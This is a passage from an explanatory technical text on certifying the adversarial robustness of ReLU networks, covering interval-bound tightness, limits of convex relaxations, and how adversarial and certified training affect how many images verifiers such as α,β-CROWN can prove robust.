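Tightness is 1 only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. This condition is severely restrictive. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the combined effect of each input on each output is positive or negative, which makes 100 signs. Mao and colleagues prove that under it at most 19 of these signs can be chosen freely. Networks without negative weights meet the condition, but they can represent fewer functions and perform worse.

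Before training, when the weights are random, tightness is low. The sum of n random terms with mixed signs typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n, so tightness falls roughly as 1/√n for a hidden layer of width n. For two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons between them, tightness is about 0.056. Tightness also falls exponentially with the number of layers.

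A ReLU network behaves like a linear one in a small enough ball around an input, because none of its neurons switch between active and inactive there. Mao and colleagues therefore compute tightness for very small balls and use it as an estimate for larger ones. On a small MNIST network, this estimate differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% for radii up to ε = 0.05, and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

They then compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. After adversarial training with PGD, tightness was 0.001, so the interval bounds were roughly a thousand times wider than necessary. When they used the interval bounds as the training loss, tightness was 0.803. The toy network suggests why adversarial training has so little effect on tightness. PGD uses the network's outputs and their gradients with respect to the input, which are identical in all three versions, so it behaves the same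 whether the bounds are tight or loose.

Stronger verifiers can certify networks with low tightness. COLT, a training method that does not use interval bounds, had a tightness of only 0.009 in the same comparison, yet earlier work had certified 60.7% of the test images for it. The interval-trained network, with a tightness of 0.803, reached 51.3%, partly because it also misclassified more clean images. Tightness indicates how well interval bounds will work on a network, but it is little guide to how well linear relaxation or branch and bound will work.

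### What intervals can never prove

Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that when interval analysis gives loose bounds for one network, there is always another that computes nearly the same function and has tight bounds. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any δ above 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. They build this network from many small bumps on a fine grid. The theorem gives no training method and no practical limit on the network's size.

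Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved what looks like the opposite. Their dataset has three points on a line: −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this. As a network, it is

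f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x between −r and r, the true minimum of the network's output is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal r at the same time and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it proves robustness around 0 only for r below 0.5.

A different network could do better, but interval bounds cannot verify any ReLU network at every radius below 1. A continuous function that classifies all three balls correctly at every such radius must equal 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds include that output on some interval strictly between them. Here the bounds include 0 on some interval inside (−1, 1), even though the function is positive there, so the proof fails.

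The two theorems are compatible because a suitable network exists for each radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them. Proving robustness at r = 0.9 requires a network whose interval bounds are less than 0.1 from the true minimum, and Baader and colleagues proved that such a network exists. At r = 0.99 the error must be below 0.01, which may take a different and larger network.

With one hidden layer, the limits are much stricter. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. Interval analysis cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. At α = 0.1, that is 25 points, even though neighbouring balls are 1.8 apart. Such networks can be robust on this data, but they have to combine ReLUs with opposite slopes to make the output rise and fall. As the input moves along the line in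 one direction, ReLUs that have switched on stay on. Their slopes largely cancel in the output, but interval analysis adds up the absolute values, so the error grows with each change of class.

These results show a limit on what training can achieve for an interval-based verifier, but they don't show that the limit matters on real images, where the balls may be far apart and the networks have many layers. Mirman and colleagues also cite a proof that converting a finished network into one that intervals can handle is NP-hard, so there is no general shortcut for doing so.

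### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU whose input lies between known limits. Salman and colleagues studied how much a verifier could prove if it used the triangle for every neuron and solved the resulting problem exactly. They also proved that many seemingly different methods, including ones that solve an equivalent "dual" problem, can't do better than this limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

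To measure it, they solved linear programs to find the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, then solved more for the outputs. The experiments took over 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks was an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. At ε = 0.1, the results were as follows.

| Method | Share of test images |
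|---|---|
| Certified by a fast linear method | 28.66% |
| Certified by the best relaxation of single neurons | 38.41% |
| Certified by a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit | 65.63% |
| Attack accuracy under PGD | 84.14% |

The mixed-integer solver proved robustness on 65.63% of the images, 27 percentage points more than the best relaxation did. For at least that additional share, the network was robust but even a perfect solution of the relaxed problem could not prove it. The solver also found a few counterexamples that PGD had missed, which lowered the upper limit on robust accuracy to 83.75%. The 18.12% of images between these two limits were still undecided when time ran out.

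Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest radius at which each image is safe for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the relaxations could certify. The sample is small, and some of this gap may exist because PGD missed closer adversarial examples.

The size of the gap depends on the network. Salman and colleagues tested another network of the same size, trained with linear bounds in its loss. At ε = 0.1, the best relaxation certified 82.76% of the images and the mixed-integer solver certified 85.55%. The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, but for some networks it leaves few robust images uncertified.

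Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions have at least one network that a relaxation can analyse exactly. For functions of one input, more precise relaxations have such networks for more functions. For functions of several inputs, they prove that no such network exists for some functions, even with the most precise single-neuron relaxation. These include some functions that are convex, piecewise linear and never decrease as an input rises.

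The maximum of two inputs is one such function. Suppose p and q lie between 0 and 1 and a network computes their maximum as q + ReLU(p − q). The true upper bound is 1, but the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to equal 0.5 when p = q = 1, which gives an upper bound of 1.5.

### Getting past the barrier

The proof failed for the toy network because the triangles allowed a = 0 and b = 0.5 at the same x. A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints on several neurons jointly. Here the constraint a − b = 0 would be enough, since it gives y = 0.5 without splitting. In a real network the relations between neurons are less obvious, and the added constraints make the optimisation problem larger.

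One such method is semidefinite relaxation, which rewrites each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and can represent how neurons in the same layer vary together. Salman and colleagues point out that it is sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation and sometimes looser, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method based on triangles. The new relaxation could not help with the toy network, though, because each neuron there has only one input, so the triangle is already the tightest convex description of that neuron alone.

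Branching works on any ReLU network because each split replaces a ReLU's triangle relaxation with two exact linear cases. A multi-neuron relaxation may verify a case that would otherwise need many more splits, but each bound takes longer to compute. Which is faster depends on how many ReLUs are unstable and how strongly the looseness of one ReLU's relaxation affects the rest, and both depend on the trained weights.

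## Does adversarial training alone raise the certified share of images?

Adversarial training raises the certified share of images compared with ordinary training, but often by much less than it raises attack accuracy. In one experiment, a complete verifier given an hour per image certified only 19% of images for an adversarially trained network with an attack accuracy of 95%, and left most of the others undecided. The number of images a verifier can decide depends on ε, the size of the network and what else the training loss penalises.

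### Ordinary and adversarial training under the same verifier

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, trained two small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one ordinarily and one with PGD adversarial training at ε = 8/255. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 512 random test images at each of five smaller radii. At ε = 0.001, they certified 82% of the images for the ordinary network and 94% for the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.004, or about 1/255, the shares were 13% and 80%, and at ε = 0.008 they were 0% and 58%.

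These numbers come from a hackathon project, and some of them look wrong. Mądry and colleagues' far larger network classified only 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after adversarial training at the same ε, so the 94% is probably a share of a smaller set of images. On MNIST, the certified share for the adversarially trained network rises from 30% at ε = 0.01 to 65% at ε = 0.08. That can't happen with one network and one set of images, because a proof for a large ball also covers every smaller ball inside it. Using a new random sample of images for each ε would explain a difference of a few points at most.

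The direction of the CIFAR-10 result is still plausible, because attacks at ε = 8/255 made the ordinary networks described earlier misclassify nearly every image.

Ordinary networks are also hard to certify at radii where they are robust. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) took small MNIST networks with no robust training and calculated the exact distance from each of 100 images to the nearest adversarial example that the network assigns to a chosen class. On average, the best lower bound from several incomplete verifiers was less than half the true distance. If such a network were robust at ε = 0.1, these verifiers could prove robustness only up to about 0.05.

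### Disproved and undecided images

Tjeng and colleagues also ran their complete verifier on all 10,000 MNIST test images for several robustly trained networks, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The verifier gives each unstable ReLU an on/off variable a. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

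Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle from the previous section. A stable ReLU needs no such variable, so the tool first proves as many ReLUs stable as it can. It starts with quick interval bounds and solves linear programs only for the ReLUs that those bounds don't prove stable. It also drops any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

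The two networks labelled "Adv" were trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights as well as PGD, so they don't show what adversarial training does alone. The other networks were trained without any attack, to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss from either a linear program or a semidefinite relaxation. The results for ε = 0.1 are below, with misclassified images counted as disproved.

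| Network and training | Certified | Disproved | Undecided | Mean time | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, linear-program bound | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0% | 3.5 s | 121 of 4,804 |
| Small convolutional, PGD and weight penalty | 92.79% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 135.7 s | 546 of 4,804 |
| Large convolutional, linear-program bound | 97.26% | 2.73% | 0.01% | 46.3 s | 312 of 48,064 |
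| Two layers of 200, PGD and weight penalty | 90.26% | 9.74% | 0% | 3.7 s | 55 of 400 |
| One layer of 500, semidefinite bound | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312.4 s | 298 of 500 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy under attack, 95.89% for the one trained on a bound and 95.90% for the one trained with PGD. The PGD network's certified share is nearly three points lower, entirely because of undecided images. If all of those images were robust, the PGD network would be slightly more robust than the other. It has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, which made it harder to verify, and the verifier took 39 times as long per image.

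Even for the PGD network, the solver settled at least half of the images without splitting any ReLU, but it went through more than 3,500 cases for each of the hardest 5%. The total number of ReLUs predicted verification time poorly. The large convolutional network had ten times as many ReLUs as the small networks, yet verifying it took a third as long as verifying the small PGD network.

Tjeng and colleagues write that adversarial training alone is enough to make significantly more ReLUs provably stable. Their evidence is the network with two layers of 200 units, which was also trained with the weight penalty, so it doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the penalty.

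PGD missed more adversarial examples as ε grew. On small convolutional networks trained on the linear-program bound, it missed them for 0.27% of the images at ε = 0.1 and 9.76% at ε = 0.4. It most often failed when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ε-ball.

They also made the one-layer network sparse by setting the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, then scaling up the rest. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The proofs became easier, so the undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23% and the certified share rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The network itself became, if anything, slightly less robust, since the solver found counterexamples for 15.03% of images instead of 14.36%.

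### From 19% to 94% certified

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested how much such changes add to plain adversarial training. They used the small convolutional design again, trained it with PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and then added one measure at a time:

1. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights towards zero.
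2. Removal of every weight smaller than 0.001.
3. Removal of ReLUs that are on, or off, for fewer than 10% of the training images. The researchers replaced them with zero or with a straight line.
4. A "ReLU stability" loss, which penalises unstable ReLUs during training.

The verifier was an updated version of the mixed-integer tool, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time |
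|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 77.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + weight penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 13.81% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 5.80% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 2.87% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 101 | 0.5 s |

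Certified accuracy rises by 75 points from the top of the table to the bottom, while attack accuracy stays within 0.4 points. The added measures let the verifier finish proofs for images on which the network had probably already been robust without them, but did not make the property hold at noticeably more inputs.

For the network in the first row, verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues ran it on only 100 images, with a longer limit of 3,600 seconds each. With so few images, the certified share for the whole test set could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The mean solve time includes timeouts, so part of the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds reflects the shorter limit used afterward. The longer limit could not have lowered the first network's certified share, so the rise to 82.17% would have been at least as large with equal limits.

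In the ladder, adversarial training alone gave a certified share of about 19%. In the earlier mixed-integer results, Tjeng and colleagues certified 92.79% for their "Adv" network of the same design. The weight penalty probably explains most of the difference.

Each row describes a single trained network. Certified robustness can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random training seed, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). The two- or three-point steps near the bottom of the table could therefore be partly due to chance, but the 63-point jump at the second row is unlikely to be.

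Xiao and colleagues credit sparsity with making an intractable problem tractable, and ReLU stability with a further speed-up of 4 to 13 times. They explain the first effect by noting that fewer non-zero weights mean fewer variables for the solver. But the weight penalty also reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505, a larger drop than the stability loss achieved later. The interval formula from the previous section would predict this, since the range of a neuron's input grows with the sum of the absolute weights feeding into it. The large jump in the second row is therefore probably due to stability as well as sparsity.

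The third row isolates the effect of sparsity better, because removing the small weights left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. Removing them still halved the solve time and raised the certified share by seven percentage points.

### The ReLU stability loss

A ReLU is stable when the lower limit l and the upper limit u on its input have the same sign, so that their product is positive. The product of the signs themselves would be a poor training loss because it is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth substitute and add up, over all ReLUs,

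−tanh(1 + l·u),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A ReLU with limits 1 and 3 contributes about −1, the lowest possible value. With limits −0.1 and 1 it contributes −0.72, and with limits −2 and 2 it contributes almost 1. The slope is steepest when l·u = −1, so training pushes hardest on ReLUs that are moderately unstable and hardly at all on those with very wide limits on both sides of zero.

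The bounds are computed with interval arithmetic, refined so that terms can cancel when they pass through ReLUs that are always on. This method can label a stable ReLU as unstable but never an unstable one as stable, so the loss penalises every unstable ReLU and some stable ones. For the MNIST network trained without the stability loss, the refined method overcounted the unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 37%, compared with 121% for plain interval arithmetic. In the first two layers the overcount was below 0.5%.

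Increasing the weight on this loss speeds up proofs but lowers accuracy. With about four times the weight used in the ladder, the MNIST network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as without the loss, and the verifier solved its cases 65 times as fast. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

The reported speed-up of 4 to 13 times covers the lighter weights on MNIST at three values of ε, and it counts only solving time. The tool must first compute bounds and build the problem. With those steps included, the average total time at ε = 0.1 fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, about three times as fast.

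On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adding the stability loss raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and attack accuracy from 31.28% to 26.78%. The verifier left 26% of the images undecided without the loss and 2.5% with it. The network trained with the loss is probably less robust, even though the verifier proved robustness on far more images. At ε = 2/255, where few images were undecided even without the loss, adding it raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

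### Larger balls and larger networks

A larger network can be more robust than a small one and still have fewer images certified. Xiao and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network with the stability loss and ran the verifier on the first 1,000 images. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the verifier certified 95.60% of the images for the larger network and 94.33% for the small one. At ε = 0.3, the larger network had higher accuracy under attack, 93.25% compared with 92.05%, but the verifier certified only 59.60% of the images, compared with 80.68% for the small network. The training may explain part of this reversal, because the researchers ran short of memory and had to use plain intervals for the larger network.

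Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), tested the effect of ε and network size with a much stronger verifier. They trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. They trained some networks with the standard PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, and others with PGD plus a penalty of their own on neurons that behave differently at nearby inputs.

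| Test ε | Small network, PGD: certified / attack accuracy | Large network, PGD: certified / attack accuracy | Large network, PGD and penalty: certified / attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.0% / 95.9% | 87.8% / 97.6% | 96.8% / 97.9% |
| 0.2 | 86.7% / 91.8% | 0.2% / 95.5% | 83.4% / 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 35.5% / 83.3% | 0.0% / 91.3% | 4.4% / 92.3% |

The small network has about 160,000 weights and the large one 1.9 million. Within each column, the network is the same and only ε changes. For the small network at ε = 0.1, adversarial training alone produced certified accuracy less than one point below attack accuracy. For the large network at ε = 0.2, almost every image that the attack could not break was undecided. Images that α,β-CROWN did not disprove took 119.8 seconds on average, just under the time limit.

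The share of stable ReLUs also fell as ε grew. In the large network with PGD training, 69.3% of the neurons were stable at ε = 0.1, 10.0% at ε = 0.2 and none at ε = 0.3. TRADES, another common form of adversarial training, gave nearly the same result as PGD, with 2.3% of images certified for the large network at ε = 0.2.

Like adversarial training, the penalty uses gradient steps to search near each image x for an input x′, but the search looks for an x′ at which the hidden layers respond as differently as possible from x. Training then makes the two responses more similar. The loss compares them in each hidden layer by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of neuron inputs, and at the final output by how far the two sets of class probabilities differ. The method needs no lower or upper limits on the neurons, so it takes less computation than the ReLU stability loss, but it does not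 guarantee that a neuron is stable throughout the ball.

For the large network at ε = 0.2, adding the penalty raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 83.4%, while attack accuracy changed by 0.4 points. As in the ladder, nearly all the gain came from images that had been undecided. On the small network at the same ε, adding the penalty lowered certified accuracy by 10.0 points and attack accuracy by 9.9. The verifier had already decided most images there, so the penalty could add few certified images, and it made the network less robust.

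When Liu and colleagues used their penalty without the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, 52.5% of the large network's neurons were stable at ε = 0.3, but α,β-CROWN certified no images. The remaining unstable neurons left too many combinations to check in two minutes.

Using the ReLU stability loss, Liu and colleagues certified at most 7.0% of images at ε = 0.3, far below the 80.68% that Xiao and colleagues had originally certified with an older verifier on a network of similar size. The original network was also trained with the weight penalty and the pruning steps, which Liu and colleagues don't mention in describing their version. If they left these out, the gap would be further evidence that sparsity accounts for much of the gain in certified images.

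Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, in *T4V* (2022), instead discouraged negative weights by penalising them nine times as heavily as positive ones in the training loss. Networks without negative weights avoid the cancellation that loosens interval bounds.

With this loss, the share of "verifiable" MNIST images rose to as much as 90% for networks with two hidden layers. Lin and colleagues count an image as verifiable if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. A fragile network could therefore score well, so they report accuracy under attack separately. Their loss also shrinks all the weights, and the networks they compare it with have no weight penalty, so the gain may not come from the signs. They compare their method with ordinary training and training on interval bounds, so the experiments don't show what it would add to PGD training.

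### Have stronger verifiers closed the gap?

For some adversarially trained networks, newer verifiers can certify almost all the images that attacks fail to break. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, BICCOS certified 75.5% of images, and attacks had shown that at most 76.5% could be robust. On CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it certified 54.5%, with an upper bound of 65.0%.

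BICCOS reuses proofs from cases that branch and bound has closed, which can shorten the search in many others. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that switch on both neuron 1 and neuron 3. Any counterexample must then leave at least one of them off. The remaining cases already meet this condition, because the split excludes the closed case from them. So BICCOS tries to repeat the proof with fewer conditions. If the proof still succeeds when only neuron 3 has to be on, the verifier can treat neuron 3 as off in every remaining case, including those where neuron 1 is off.

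Progress on CNN-B-Adv has been steady but slow. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) quotes results in which an older tool, PRIMA, left 27% of the images undecided after an average of 344 seconds, while α,β-CROWN left 18.5% undecided after 32 seconds. On another CIFAR-10 network in the same comparison, both tools decided every image, and both took about two seconds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reran several versions of α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv. The basic version certified 47.0%, BICCOS 51.0%, and BICCOS with a new bound-tightening method 51.5%. The BICCOS result was 3.5 points lower than in its own paper, a larger difference than the 0.5 points the new method added.

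Larger networks remain difficult to verify. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which tested networks with 14 to 32 million weights, describes adversarially trained CIFAR networks as challenging for the verifier α,β-CROWN. With the paper's technique, the verifier solved more cases in less time on all four benchmarks.

Better verifiers don't fully explain the higher certified shares at small ε. Liu and colleagues also tested a PGD-trained network about the same size as the one on which the mixed-integer tool had certified 19% of images in 2018. At ε = 0.1, α,β-CROWN certified 93.0% of the images, and attack accuracy was 94.3%. But this network was trained at ε = 0.3, three times the test radius, while the 2018 network was trained at ε = 0.1. At a test radius of 0.3, α,β-CROWN certified only 8.2% of the images, although attack accuracy was still 80.0%.

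## What is gained by training against the verifier's own bounds?

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the training loss. Verifiers can certify the resulting networks on far more images than they can for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy rises from about 1% to about 65%, while clean accuracy falls by seven to ten points. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has stayed near 35%, and clean accuracy falls by about 24 points.

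Both kinds of training try to lower the worst loss in the ε-ball, but they approximate it from opposite sides:

loss at the attack's input ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bound

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. Certified training minimises the right-hand side. It takes the verifier's lower limit mᵢ on the margin over each wrong class i and computes

ln(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ)).

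If this is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, every mᵢ is positive, which proves robustness for that image.

Training can lower the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss by moving the decision boundary further from the inputs or by bringing the bound closer to the true worst-case loss. Only the first change makes the network more robust.

### A bound from linear programming

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on a bound from linear relaxation. They replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle. Finding the smallest margin that the triangles allow is then a linear program, but solving one for every image and every wrong class during training would take far too long. Instead they use the dual, a maximisation problem paired with the original minimisation. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid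 lower bound on the margin, so a quick guess is enough, and a poor guess only loosens the bound.

The dual has almost the same structure as the backward pass that computes gradients. It starts from the difference between two scores and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights. At each unstable ReLU with limits l and u, Wong and Kolter multiply by the fixed slope u/(u − l). The result is a linear function of the input, and the lower limit on the margin is

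value of the linear function at x − ε · (sum of its absolute coefficients) − a charge for unstable ReLUs.

The charge is a sum over the unstable ReLUs that lower the margin. Each one adds the height of its triangle at zero times the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient. In the toy network from the section on why verifiers fail, the coefficients of x cancel and the charge is 0.5, so the lower limit is again 0.

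Training on this limit therefore discourages both large total weights and unstable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues later added separate penalties to PGD training for a similar purpose.

The method also needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron. Computing them beyond the first layer takes further backward passes, which make the method slow and use a lot of memory on large networks.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network whose error under any attack was provably below 5.8%. A semidefinite method from the same period had guaranteed an error of at most 35%, on a network with only two layers. The 5.8% may have been pessimistic, since Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier later put the error at 4.38% for a small convolutional network trained on a linear-program bound.

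### The interval loss

IBP training uses the much cheaper interval bounds. Suppose a network has one input, x = 1, with ε = 0.5. The score of the correct class is a = ReLU(2x), and the score of the only other class is b = ReLU(3x − 3). One training step runs as follows:

1. Start with the image as the centre and ε as the radius, here 1 and 0.5.
2. At each linear layer, compute the new centre with the weights and the new radius with the absolute weights. The input to a has centre 2 and radius 1, and the input to b has centre 0 and radius 1.5.
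3. At each ReLU, replace negative limits by zero. Now a lies between 1 and 3, and b between 0 and 1.5.
4. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. These worst-case scores are 1 and 1.5, so the margin is −0.5.
5. Compute the usual loss from the worst-case scores. It is ln(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.97.
6. Update the weights to lower this loss.

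The network is robust. Its smallest margin is 1, at x = 0.5, and the true worst loss is 0.31. The interval bound misses this because it allows a = 1 and b = 1.5 together.

The upper limit on b's input is 1.5 times its weight plus its constant, so step 6 lowers both the weight and the constant. Suppose the weight falls from 3 to 2 and the constant stays at −3. The input to b then lies between −2 and 0, b is off throughout the ball, and the interval limit on the margin rises from −0.5 to 1. The true smallest margin was 1 before the change and is still 1, so the change improves only the margin that can be proved.

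PGD training would not make this change. The attack moves to x = 0.5, where b is already off, so the gradient with respect to b's weight is zero.

With random initial weights, the interval bounds of a deep network are so wide that training on them directly is unstable. In the original recipe, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, ε grows from zero to its final value over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. Over the same period, training shifts from the clean loss to the interval loss:

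κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · interval loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) shortened this schedule. The method starts from weights scaled to keep the interval widths under control, normalises the values in every layer, and adds penalties that stabilise the bounds. It certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs, and training used 20 to 60 times less computation than the previous best methods.

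### Why do tighter bounds train worse networks?

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that intervals are a better choice for training than linear relaxation, even though linear relaxation proves more on an ordinary network. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certified on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as ε grew, then took the area under the curve. A higher score means a tighter relaxation.

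| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Continuous loss? | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
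| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

Training with intervals, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network on both datasets. The one exception in the other tests was a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, where 41.1% of images were certified after training with CROWN-IBP (R) and 40.4% after training with intervals.

Tightness itself cannot be harmful. If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies. It would therefore do at least as well with the looser one's best weights, and at least as well again with its own. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent fails to find the tighter relaxation's best weights, and they propose two reasons.

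Some relaxations have jumps in their loss as the weights change. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by zero if its input z can go at least as far below zero as above, and by z otherwise. With w at 0 or just below, the lower bound on the output is 1. With w just above 0, CROWN uses z instead and the bound drops to almost 0, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. The gradient just below w = 0 is zero, so it does not reflect the drop. The relaxation hBox has a similar jump where a ReLU becomes stable, because it switches there from an interval to the exact line.

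The second reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope u/(u − l) is a fraction whose top and bottom both depend on the weights, and each layer adds up many such fractions before the next layer forms new ones. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along a fixed direction and study the final bound as a function of δ. For intervals, this function is piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree, by their formula, can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Real losses may be simpler than this upper limit, but the researchers found that DeepZ's loss was highly sensitive from early in training.

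The evidence in the table is a correlation across five relaxations that differ in several ways. Jovanović and colleagues tested discontinuity more directly by widening intervals before every ReLU by an amount that jumps as the weights change. With a maximum widening of 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% with the fewest jumps and 57.0% with the most, although the looseness was comparable. Widening every interval by the full amount, without any jumps, gave 80.0%. Frequent jumps can therefore harm training, but a few did less harm than a slightly looser bound.

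Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar diagnosis by tracking the loss during training. On CIFAR-10 they raised ε to 8/255 over 120 epochs. While ε was small, Wong and Kolter's relaxation had a lower loss than intervals (0.85 against 1.64), as expected from its tighter bounds. By the end, intervals did slightly better, with a test error of 73.19% against 73.91% for the relaxation. The relaxation's loss also varied much more along the gradient direction, so a training step was less likely to change the loss as expected from the gradient.

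Lee and colleagues prove that the change in the loss gradient from one step to the next depends on how smoothly the slopes in the relaxation vary with the weights. Intervals bound each ReLU by flat lines, so these slopes are always zero. To test the idea, they designed a relaxation that is tight but has a smoother loss, and training with it lowered the error to 70.92%. At small radii such as 2/255, smoothness matters less and Wong and Kolter's tighter bound tends to do better.

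CROWN-IBP combines the two kinds of bound. It computes the limits on hidden neurons with intervals and the final margins with linear relaxation, then mixes those margins with pure interval margins:

(1 − β) · interval margin + β · CROWN-IBP margin.

Training usually starts at β = 1 and ends at β = 0, so it uses the tighter bound first and the smoother one later. The "(R)" version in the table above keeps β at 1 throughout.

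*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main certified-training methods in one code library with systematically tuned settings. CROWN-IBP certified more CIFAR-10 images than pure IBP at ε = 2/255 (57.11% compared with 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% compared with 35.28%).

Another remedy is to average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns each jump into a slope. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proves that the averaged loss is continuous and smooth under mild conditions. But Mao and colleagues still describe intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

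### Mixing attacks with intervals

Pure interval training severely limits what the network can compute because it requires tight interval bounds, which stronger verifiers do not need. Newer methods therefore apply the interval loss only in part and leave the rest of the proof to a strong verifier after training. Their losses usually lie between the attack loss and the interval loss, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness by itself.

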